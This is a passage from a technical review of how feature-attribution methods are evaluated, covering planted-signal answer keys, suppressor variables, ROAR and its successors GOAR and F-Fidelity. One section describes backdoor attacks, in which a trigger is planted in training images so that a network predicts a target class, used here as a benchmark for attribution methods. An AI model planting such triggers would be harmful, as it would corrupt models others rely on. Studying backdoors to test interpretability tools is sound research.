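The weakness with missing signals has appeared in a small language model and in image classifiers, and there is no obvious reason larger models would avoid it. The recommendation to use the length of the gradient is less likely to carry over, since it already failed to do so between BERT and the LSTM. A developer who wants to rely on an attribution method for a new language model would do better to follow the advice of Zhou and colleagues and first check whether the method finds a known feature in a version of the model trained so that it must use that feature.

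## 2020–2025: Whether the planted signal is the right answer

This advice assumes that planting a feature in the training data determines what a faithful map should highlight, but experimenters control only the data, not what the network learns from it. The network may use a different cue, only part of the planted signal, or features unrelated to the label. A map that doesn't match the planted signal may therefore be right about the network. A reliance check removes only some of this doubt, because it shows that the signal affects the network's output but not which part of the signal does, or what else the network uses.

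### Another cue, or part of the signal

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this objection about graph neural networks, whose inputs are linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Researchers had tested attribution methods for these networks by planting a small pattern of nodes, or motif, and checking whether the methods found it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways this kind of test can go wrong.

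One problem involves the bias, a constant that a network adds to a score. Suppose graphs of class A contain one motif and graphs of class B contain another. A network could always give class A a score of 5, and give class B a score of 10 if it detects B's motif and 0 if it doesn't. This network classifies every graph correctly, yet deleting A's motif doesn't change its scores. A method that doesn't highlight A's motif is therefore correct, but it counts as wrong under the answer key. The watermark tests of Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with images that the network recognised by the absence of a watermark.

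A bad method can also score well against the planted signal. If the motif always lies next to the node that the network classifies, a method that highlights the nearest neighbours will find it without examining the network. Conversely, if the network performs poorly, a method may miss the motif because the network never learned it.

Even a network that uses the motif may need only part of it. A common motif is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the whole house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so does the square or the triangle alone. A map that highlights only the triangle may therefore be complete. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that leads to the correct prediction and using it as the ground truth. This removes unnecessary nodes, but a network doesn't necessarily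 rely on the smallest motif that would be enough.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid these problems, and found that leading methods failed when the planted explanation was large. The methods may be at fault, but a network is also more likely to be able to make its prediction from only part of the planted pattern when that pattern is large.

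A network trained on images can also reach perfect accuracy without using everything planted in them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. It reached 100% accuracy in training, but their tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge.

Researchers still rely on accuracy as evidence that the planted signal is the right answer. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted filled and empty circles, squares and triangles onto pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. They conclude that any attribution on the background is an error. The accuracy shows that the networks can recognise the shapes on unfamiliar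 backgrounds. But a network can detect a shape's outline only by its contrast with the surrounding pixels, and an empty square presumably differs from a filled one in having background inside. A faithful map could well highlight those background pixels, even though they don't indicate the class by themselves.

### A useful feature that predicts nothing

Background pixels of this kind resemble suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the label but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. The noise feature in the discussion of ROAR's toy problem was one. To see what different methods make of a suppressor, suppose that the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the noise $n$ is −2, 0 or 2, and all six combinations are equally common. The model receives two features:

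$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

| $y$ | $n$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

On its own, $x_2$ does not help predict the label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. A model that uses only $x_1$ can be right in at most four of the six cases, because the values 1 and −1 each occur once with each label. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is right in all six.

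Here are the scores that several methods give to $(x_1, x_2)$ for two of the inputs:

| Method | Input (3, 2) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients or occlusion, with a baseline of zero | (3, −2) | (1, −2) |
| SHAP, overwriting absent features with their average | (3, −2) | (1, −2) |
| SHAP, expected output given the features present | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
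| Covariance of each feature with the output | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Most of the methods give $x_2$ a substantial score. The version of SHAP that uses the expected output gives $x_2$ a score of zero at $(3, 2)$, where $x_1 = 3$ determines the label. At $(1, 2)$, where $x_1$ does not determine the label, it divides the credit equally between the two features. Only the covariance between each feature and the output, computed across the whole dataset, always gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

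### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a method should not highlight $x_2$. They define the features that a method may highlight as those with a statistical connection to the label:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}}^{+} = \{\, d \mid X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". This answer key is based on the data, so the experimenter knows it before training any model. A key based on the model would list the features the model uses. In the example, the data-based key contains only $x_1$ and the model-based key contains both.

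Their benchmark extends the example to 8 × 8-pixel images. The class determines a pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. A second pattern, the distractor, covers the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength varies randomly between images. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covers the whole image. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

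They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from the answer key gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Because a classifier may not need every informative pixel, they also used a measure that depends only on the highest-scored pixels and does not penalise a map for leaving out some informative ones.

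With a strong signal, Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. The first two produce one map for the whole dataset, and the other two apply a similar idea to neural networks. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well. LIME levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle the values of one feature at a time and measure how much worse the model performs. The shuffling methods and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

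Pattern had an advantage because, for a linear model, it equals the covariance in the last row of the table above. With enough data, it recovers the pattern that the experimenters used as the correct answer. Haufe, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, had proposed Pattern in 2014. The PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for single images also closely matched each method's average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

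The shuffling methods also scored poorly, even though shuffling a feature is a fairly direct way to measure how much a model relies on it. The sparseness of the resulting maps explains only part of their low AUROC. If such a measurement does little better than guessing on a benchmark, the benchmark is testing something other than faithfulness.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to one linear and three non-linear tasks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, describes it as 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, each with a tetromino (a shape made of four squares) on a noisy background. Clark and colleagues found that popular methods gave importance to pixels statistically unrelated to the class and often did not significantly outperform random scores or edge detectors.

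This result could mean that the methods failed to find what the networks used, or that the networks used the background to cancel noise and the methods correctly marked it as important. Comparing the attributions with the answer key does not show which explanation is right.

### Whether the noise feature deserves credit

The argument for giving $x_2$ no credit is that people misread a high score. Wilming and colleagues imagine a blood marker that reveals a disease but has different normal levels in men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a high score may conclude that it is a risk factor, although the disease is equally common in both sexes. Wilming and colleagues also criticise the LIME paper for suggesting that a doctor can use highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a prediction,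 since some of them might be suppressors.

The argument for giving $x_2$ credit is that the model uses it. Replacing $x_2$ with zero in the example lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%. Retraining without $x_2$ does not help, because $x_1$ alone allows no more than 67%. An engineer who disconnected the sensor for $x_2$ because its score was zero would make the system much less accurate.

The data-based definition also misses features that matter only in combination. In the product dataset from *Learning to Explain*, each of the two relevant features is independent of the label on its own, so the definition counts both as unimportant and leaves nothing for a method to highlight. Wilming and colleagues call their definition preliminary and tested it only on linear data, where this problem does not arise.

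No method that uses only the model and the input can satisfy the definition in general. Suppose $x_1$ is a person's income, $x_2$ is their spending, the two are independent, and the label is whether the person saves money. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is again right every time, but now both features are connected with the label. Because the model is the same as before, a method that uses only the model and the input must give the same scores in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores of many methods for a two-feature problem of this kind. Those that give the suppressor exactly zero, including Pattern and FIRM, all use information about the data as well as the model.

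Under the usual definition of faithfulness in this literature, $x_2$ should get credit. The doctor's mistake is a real danger, but it comes from treating a map of what the model uses as evidence about the disease. A map that hid the model's use of sex would also cause problems. A method like Pattern is better suited to learning about the disease, but it may not reveal everything the model depends on.

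### Backdoor triggers

One response to a dispute about what the model uses is to control the model more tightly. Security researchers already had a way to do this, the backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then classifies ordinary images correctly but predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears.

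An early benchmark by Lin, Lee and Celik tested whether attribution methods could locate visible triggers. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that it did not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the network's answer. Their own benchmark, BackX, edits the image as well as comparing regions:

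1. Retrain a network on data that include triggered images with the target label.
2. Take a clean image $x$ and its triggered version $\tilde{x}$, and compute a map explaining the target-class score for $\tilde{x}$.
3. In the triggered image, replace the top-scored pixels with the same pixels from the clean image. If $S$ is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the recovered image is
$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} \odot (1 - S) + x \odot S$$
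where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. Check whether the network still gives the target class.

Replacing the pixels that a good map highlights should remove the trigger and restore the right answer. This deletion test has unusually good replacement pixels because the experimenters know what was underneath the trigger, so they don't need grey squares or blur. Yang and colleagues also never retrain the network between computing the map and testing it, which they consider an advantage over ROAR. They acknowledge that a partly recovered image may still differ slightly from anything in the training data.

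They also measure how much of the trigger lies among the top-scored pixels, and how far both class scores return to their original values. Suppose the trigger raises the target score from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class score from 10 to 1, and both are 4 after recovery. The target score has lost 80% of its increase, but the true class score has regained only 33% of its loss. Measuring both scores guards against crediting a method for finding pixels whose alteration disrupts the network's output without undoing the trigger's effect.

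The main experiment used a semi-transparent watermark as the trigger, ResNet-18 networks, and three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and traffic signs. The researchers compared nine methods in three families:

| Family | Methods | Result with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM combined with gradients | Best on CIFAR-10 |
| Integration | Integrated gradients and three variants | Best on traffic signs, and the most consistent across datasets |
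| Activation maps | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Generally worst |

SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of integrated gradients, were the best at locating the trigger. Grad-CAM improved greatly when combined with gradients, probably because its own maps are too coarse. It did best in Yang and Kim's tests with large pasted objects, since a coarse map can mark a dog well enough even if it can't pick out the pixels of a watermark. With invisible triggers that differed from image to image, Grad-CAM and FullGrad came closer to the other methods. All nine methods were better at lowering the score of the target class than at restoring the true one.

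As in ROAR, the sign of the scores mattered. The three gradient methods did better on every dataset when the researchers ranked pixels by the absolute value of the score, so the final comparison used absolute values for these methods and signed values for the others. The researchers also used the activation-map methods to explain probabilities and the rest to explain raw class scores. These choices seem sensible, but the team made them by looking at results on the same benchmark, so the final figures may somewhat overstate how well every family performs. The team left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, partly because of the computation they require. It also excluded LRP because it violates axioms such as completeness, although the plain gradient isn't complete either.

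The biggest remaining doubt is which part of the trigger the network uses. An attack success rate of up to 100% shows that the whole watermark is enough to change the answer, not that every pixel of it matters. This seems to be a practical problem, because making the watermark more visible did not help the methods find more of it. Yang and colleagues think that a conspicuous trigger is easy to learn and so needs less fine adjustment of the weights. Another possible explanation is that the network can recognise a clear watermark from a fragment, in which case a faithful map would highlight only the fragment and have low recall. Checking whether the network's answer changes, as in step 4, is less vulnerable to this problem.

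### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues went further and chose all of their networks' weights by hand instead of training them. In their main example, the pictures contain patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to identify the most common patch colour.

The construction uses only standard operations. For a whole number $x$, such as the red value of a pixel, the function

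$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ therefore gives 1 only if $x = N$. The network runs such a detector on the red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if all three values match the colour and 0 if any of them doesn't. Later layers add up the matches. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained classifier.

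Every patch pixel now counts equally. Pixels of a given colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it. Zhang and colleagues compared each map with these correct pixels using the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on the correct pixels with the share of those pixels that the map covers. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

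| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for deep networks | Passed if sign was ignored, failed on positive and on negative pixels separately |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the picture into regions |
| Integrated gradients | Failed with a black baseline, passed with the true background colour |
| Occlusion | Also passed only with the true background colour |
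| Grad-CAM and two methods that search for a mask | Passed on positive pixels, against a blurred answer key |

DeepSHAP found the patches but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. This is an error under any interpretation, because those pixels do exactly the same thing in the network. It is less clear that integrated gradients failed. The true background has the value 20 in each colour channel, so the black baseline was only slightly off, and nobody knows the true baseline for a photograph. But if a network responds differently to black and dark grey, the background pixels do contribute to the change in output from a black baseline.

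The known answer also allowed the researchers to test the deletion test itself. They gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the intended set, in imitation of the way trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. They then ranked attribution methods in two ways, by the answer key and by tests that alter the input. The correlations between the rankings were:

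| Test | With unpredictable responses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n, which compares scores with the effect of removing random groups of pixels | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This supports the 2017 objection about distribution shift, and is consistent with Picard and colleagues' view that the shift is a worse problem for insertion than for deletion. But even when the network completely ignored unfamiliar colours, the deletion test did not come close to reproducing the true ranking.

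Setting the weights by hand makes it clear what the network uses, but the network may be too unlike a trained one for the results to carry over. Each of its detectors responds to only one exact shade, and its task requires counting rather than recognition. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation and conclude only that a method that fails on one network of the kind it is meant for is not always faithful on such networks. Passing a test on one network proves little. The conclusion also depends on the pass mark, since LIME with one way of dividing the picture passed at 0.5 and failed at 0.6.

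### What the impossibility theorems prove

A benchmark can reveal failures only in the networks it tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether some failures are unavoidable. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

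Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. A user wants to know whether the output changes when the feature moves between 0.9 and 1.1. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its score to equal the whole change in output, $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider four possible networks:

| Network | Output between 0.9 and 1.1 | $f(1)$ | $f(0)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
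| A | Constant at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Constant at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A score of 0 or 1 is compatible with both kinds of behaviour near the input, so the user cannot determine which kind is present from the score. But the gradient immediately separates A and C from B and D.

The main theorem generalises this to many features and to any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. Call one of them the null hypothesis and the other the alternative. A user applies some rule to the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. The specificity of the rule is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, both in the worst case over all the networks in question. Then

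$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem requires the baseline to put some weight outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also requires the possible networks to be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with almost any piecewise linear behaviour further away. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores are informative.

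The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that networks trained on real data behave like A to D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed more than for most features. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

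This task is demanding for images because each feature was a single pixel. It also concerns small changes, whereas integrated gradients and SHAP measure the difference from a baseline. The experiments confirm that people should not use these scores to predict the effects of small changes, but they are weaker evidence about whether the scores can identify a watermark.

Completeness can help with a planted signal. If the baseline for integrated gradients is the same photograph without the watermark, every pixel outside the watermark equals its baseline and gets a score of zero. The scores inside the watermark must then add up to $f(\text{with}) - f(\text{without})$, which is the effect that a reliance check measures. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the user is now asking about the baseline itself. However, a user who can remove the watermark to make this baseline doesn't need an attribution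 method to find it.

The theorems therefore suggest that when integrated gradients or SHAP fails a planted-signal test, the test may require information that the method's scores cannot provide. They do not explain the failures of guided backpropagation or attention, which are not complete methods, and they do not show that every attribution method must fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then testing the network directly. Suppose the output can change at most as fast as the feature, and a user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Their formula for the chance of detecting it with $n$ random trials is

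$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\Big)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five trials give a 92% chance, with no false alarms, but the number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 trials for a chance of over 90%. This is feasible for checking a suspected watermark but not for searching a whole photograph, which is why people use attribution maps in the first place.

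### What to check in a planted-signal result

The meaning of a low score depends on whether the answer key lists what the network uses or what predicts the label. If it lists what predicts the label, a method may score low only because it reported a suppressor. A claim about faithfulness needs evidence that the class scores hardly move when the supposedly irrelevant parts of the input are changed, for example by swapping backgrounds between images. Checking only whether the predicted class changes is too crude, as the null block in BlockMNIST showed.

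It also matters whether a study tested removing only part of the planted signal. If half a watermark has the same effect as the whole, an attribution map that highlights only that half has not missed anything, so the share of the watermark it covers is the wrong measure.

Experimenters should compare a method's high score with that of a method that has no access to the network, such as an edge detector, and with its own score on a second network that ignores the signal. When Adebayo and colleagues included such networks in their tests on dog photographs, the apparent success of the maps largely disappeared. The baseline, the treatment of negative attributions and the choice of output can each reverse a result, so experimenters should fix them before seeing how the methods score.

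## 2023–2026: How the shape of the removed region changes the score

ROAR compares attribution methods with rankings that ignore the network, including a random one, but pixels can be chosen at random in more than one way. In 2019, the random baseline scattered the removed pixels over the whole photograph. The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suspected that the test might favour coarse maps over fine ones. One reviewer noted that the successful methods removed whole objects, and expected Grad-CAM's coarse maps to do something similar. Another suggested a step to make every method remove equally coarse patches, so that the maps would differ only in where the patches were.

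### Scattered pixels and rectangles

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. If one pixel is missing from a patch of blue feathers, a network can infer it from the pixels around it. This works well even when most of the picture is gone. If 90% of the pixels are removed at random, the chance that at least one of a missing pixel's eight neighbours survives is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$, and the chance that at least one of the 24 pixels within two steps survives is $1 - 0.9^{24} \approx 92\%$. The network therefore still receives a rough version of the whole picture. If the same share of pixels is instead removed as one central square from a photograph 224 pixels wide, only a border about six pixels wide remains.

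Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the difference on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from each picture, then retrained the network as in ROAR. The table gives the accuracy after retraining. Random guessing would give about 0.5%.

| Share of the picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
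|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One random rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Removing a rectangle that covers 10% of an image lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels that cover 70% of it. Neither mask depends on the network or the image, so the 57-point accuracy gap between them at 90% removal comes entirely from the shape of the removed region. Mask leakage can't explain the gap, because a random mask contains no information about the class.

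### Blurring the map

To test whether attribution maps benefit in the same way, Song and colleagues smoothed maps before using them to rank the pixels. They used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby. Both operations use only the map, so they cannot correct it with further information from the photograph or the network.

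The experiments covered CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed. Both kinds of smoothing generally improved the ROAR score, most clearly on CUB-200, though the benefit varied with the method and the share of pixels removed. The results for ROAD were similar, as expected, because its filling restores isolated pixels best. The team squared most of the attribution scores before ranking, so the sign issue that affected the original ROAR results is unlikely to explain the improvement.

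Grad-CAM was the main exception, with no clear benefit from smoothing. Its maps are already smooth, so further smoothing changes little.

The team also measured how smooth each mask was, using its total variation. With $M_{u,v} = 1$ for a removed pixel and 0 for any other, this is

$$\text{TV}(M) = \sum_{u,v} \big(|M_{u+1,v} - M_{u,v}| + |M_{u,v+1} - M_{u,v}|\big)$$

Total variation counts the places where a removed pixel borders a remaining one. A hundred isolated pixels have a total variation of 400, while a 10 × 10 square has 40. Among unsmoothed maps, those with lower total variation left the retrained network less accurate, which counts as a better score. A linear fit accounted for most of the differences between methods, with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.96.

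The relationship is very strong, but it does not prove that smoothness causes the good scores. Each line is fitted to only a few methods. Objects in photographs are also compact, so a faithful map of a network that recognises objects might well be smoother than an unfaithful one. The random rectangles are better evidence that shape affects the score, because they carry no information about the network.

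### Less information and a better score

Song and colleagues argue that blurring should not help, on the basis of a theorem called the data processing inequality. In plain words, processing a message cannot add information about its source. A photocopy of a letter may be easier to read than the original, but it can't reveal anything about the writer that the original did not contain. Here the source is the attribution method as applied to a particular network, $E$, and the message is the attribution map, $A$. Write $\tilde{A}$ for the smoothed map, $X$ for the photograph and $I$ for mutual information, as above. Then

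$$I(E;A \mid X) \;\ge\; I(E;\tilde{A} \mid X)$$

The smoothed map contains no more information about the network than the original. If ROAR scores measured this information, smoothing would not improve them.

They conjecture that a map can lose information about the model and still score better, and offer their experiments as support. An example with two features shows how this is possible. Suppose $x_1$ always equals the label, and $x_2$ equals it three times out of four. Model A uses only $x_1$ and model B uses only $x_2$. A faithful map gives the higher score to the feature that the model uses, so the map identifies the model. If we replace every map with the scores $(1, 0)$, the maps for the two models become identical and reveal nothing about either. The table shows the accuracy of a new model after removing the top-ranked feature.

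| Model being explained | Faithful map | Map that is always $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, which uses $x_1$ | 75% | 75% |
| B, which uses $x_2$ | 100% | 75% |

Lower accuracy is better in ROAR, so the uninformative map scores equally well for model A and better for model B. It scores better for model B because $x_1$ is the more informative feature in the data, regardless of which feature the model uses. This is the same objection the reviewer raised about decoy digits, but here it can be stated exactly in terms of information.

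The step from the theorem to the photographs is less secure, because a map can become more accurate while losing information. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels are equally important, and a method gives each the right score plus independent random noise. Averaging the nine scores cuts the typical error to a third, although the average contains no information that the original scores lacked. SmoothGrad relies on a similar idea. Some of the improvement from blurring could therefore be real, but the experiments don't show how much. A purely benign explanation is still hard to accept, because a random rectangle gains so much from its shape even though it has no underlying truth to recover.

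### The 2019 headline again

The claim that many popular methods are no better than random guessing depends on the random baseline. Randomly scattered pixels are an easy baseline to beat, yet the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation failed to beat it when pixels were ranked by signed score. They would presumably have done far worse against random rectangles. But their maps consist largely of specks, and removing specks could hardly score as well in this test as removing a rectangle, even if the specks were exactly the pixels that the original network used.

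Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, also found that both ROAR and ROAD ranked all the attribution methods they tested below random pixels, on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The methods' failure to beat scattered pixels therefore does not seem to be limited to the original experiment.

The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is more doubtful. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, they beat random pixels by 52 and 53 points. A random rectangle beat random pixels by 57 points on CUB-200. Averaging over noisy copies makes maps smoother, so part of the two methods' success may have come from removing connected regions, whether or not those regions mattered to the network.

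This is an inference from separate experiments. Song and colleagues did not test random rectangles on ImageNet, the training differed, and a SmoothGrad-Squared mask is not a rectangle. Results do not transfer well even between similar datasets. Removing 90% of the pixels at random left 62% accuracy on CUB-200 but only 38% on Birdsnap, though both consist of bird photographs. The comparison makes shape a plausible explanation for the 2019 result but does not show how much of that result it accounts for.

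Results at 90% removal are the least useful for judging whether an attribution method can locate the object in a photograph, because a compact region covering that much of the image will hide most of the object almost wherever the region is placed. At 10% removal, the method has to locate the object, and a random region of the same shape will often miss it.

### Reporting smoothness and matching the shape

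The easiest remedy is to report how smooth the masks are. Song and colleagues recommend publishing measures such as total variation alongside ROAR scores. Readers could then see whether a method does better than others whose masks are equally smooth. However, this does not correct the score itself. If the most faithful method also produces the smoothest masks, a statistical adjustment for smoothness would understate its faithfulness.

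A random baseline with a matching shape would give a more direct answer. For example, experimenters could flip each attribution map from left to right before removing pixels. The flipped mask would differ from the original only in location. It would have the same size and total variation, and its outline would carry as much information about the class because flipping is reversible. If the original mask lowers accuracy much more than the flipped one, location must matter. The comparison would be conservative because photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the two masks would often overlap. It would still involve retraining, so it could not show that the original network used the removed pixels.

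Better replacement pixels are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. Picard and colleagues compared fillings by how much they reduced the network's class scores and how unusual they made the images. No existing filling did well on both, including one that used a separate model to paint in the missing region. Fillings that kept the images normal tended to leave more information behind. The team improved the trade-off by filling the region from an artificial image designed to produce no activity in the network's penultimate layer. The experiments used deletion and insertion tests without retraining, so they do not show whether the new filling would reduce ROAR's preference for smooth masks.

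### Geometric ROAR

Park and colleagues propose to stop deleting whole pixels, objecting that ROAR leaves each pixel either intact or completely erased. If several pixels are each enough to identify the class, accuracy falls only when the last of them is removed, so the order in which the others are removed makes no difference. The result also depends on how the data are represented. If two classes differ in three pixels, ROAR has to remove all three, but it would have to remove only one number if the same images were expressed in coordinates that put the whole difference into that number.

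Their method, geometric ROAR or GOAR, treats the attribution map as a direction in which to change the picture:

1. Compute the map $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Subtract a multiple of the map from the image, starting with a small amount and increasing it.
3. Add a little noise and clean the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones.
4. Retrain on the altered images, and count every image misclassified at this strength or a lower one.

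The third step is meant to prevent leakage, since a new network could otherwise learn to recognise the subtracted pattern. When the team left this step out, every attribution method again scored worse than random. The fourth step uses a running count because a large enough change can push images of two classes past each other, making them easy to separate again.

One test used artificial data with 64 features. Each feature averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise low enough that any single feature would identify the class more than 95% of the time. The test compared attributions made by adding increasing amounts of noise to the gradient of a trained network. GOAR gave lower scores to the noisier versions, while ROAR and ROAD did not distinguish them.

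All 64 features are equally informative, so no ranking is better than another, and ROAR correctly treated the rankings as equal. The noise corrupted the direction of the gradient, which ROAR is not meant to measure. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is a reasonable way to rank them, but maintain that it can't distinguish between different orderings of the pixels that matter.

They also compared GOAR with OpenXAI, a benchmark that scores attributions against the known workings of simple models such as logistic regression. The main measure of agreement was the overlap between a method's top features and the correct ones. Across attribution methods, the correlation between this overlap and the test's own score was:

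| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 |

These figures strongly favour GOAR, but the comparison may not be neutral. A test can agree with a method because both measure the same thing, as in the three columns of the linear example. The natural answer key for a logistic regression is its list of coefficients, which the gradient reproduces up to scale. GOAR also suits gradients because a gradient is a direction in which to change the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP instead produce scores that divide up an output, and subtracting those scores from a picture has a less clear meaning. In the experiments on real data, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently came first.

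GOAR requires a diffusion model as well as retraining. Cleaning all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card, which is manageable for such small pictures. Another limitation is that diffusion models are poor at removing smooth, gradual patterns, so the trace of a smooth map may survive the cleaning and help the retrained network. If so, GOAR might penalise smooth maps, which ROAR rewards.

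### F-Fidelity

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune one copy of the original network rather than training a new network for each attribution method. The fine-tuning images have up to a tenth of their pixels blacked out at random. Because the masks don't depend on an attribution map, the copy can't learn anything about the class from them.

To test a map, they take its $s$ highest-scored pixels and remove a random selection of them. In a picture with $n$ pixels, the number removed is

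$$\min(0.5\,s,\; 0.1\,n)$$

For a picture of 1,000 pixels, the test would remove a random 50 of the top 100, or a random 100 of the top 300. It repeats this 50 times with different selections and averages the fall in accuracy. Removing at most a tenth of the pixels keeps the test images close to those used in fine-tuning, and choosing them at random blurs the outline of the highlighted region.

The fine-tuning works as intended. With a random tenth of the pixels blacked out, the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy's fell only from 73.1% to 73.0%. Song and colleagues expect the problem they found in ROAR to extend to other tests that alter the input. But these accuracy figures suggest that the preference could be reversed in a deletion test without retraining, with scattered masks looking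 better because the network hasn't been trained to handle them.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took maps from established methods and made five versions of each with increasing amounts of random noise. Assuming that noise always makes a map worse, the correct ranking runs from least to most noisy. In the table, −1 means a test ranked the maps in exactly the right order when the top-scored pixels were removed, and +1 means it reversed the order. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

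| Maps and dataset | Deletion test | ROAR | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
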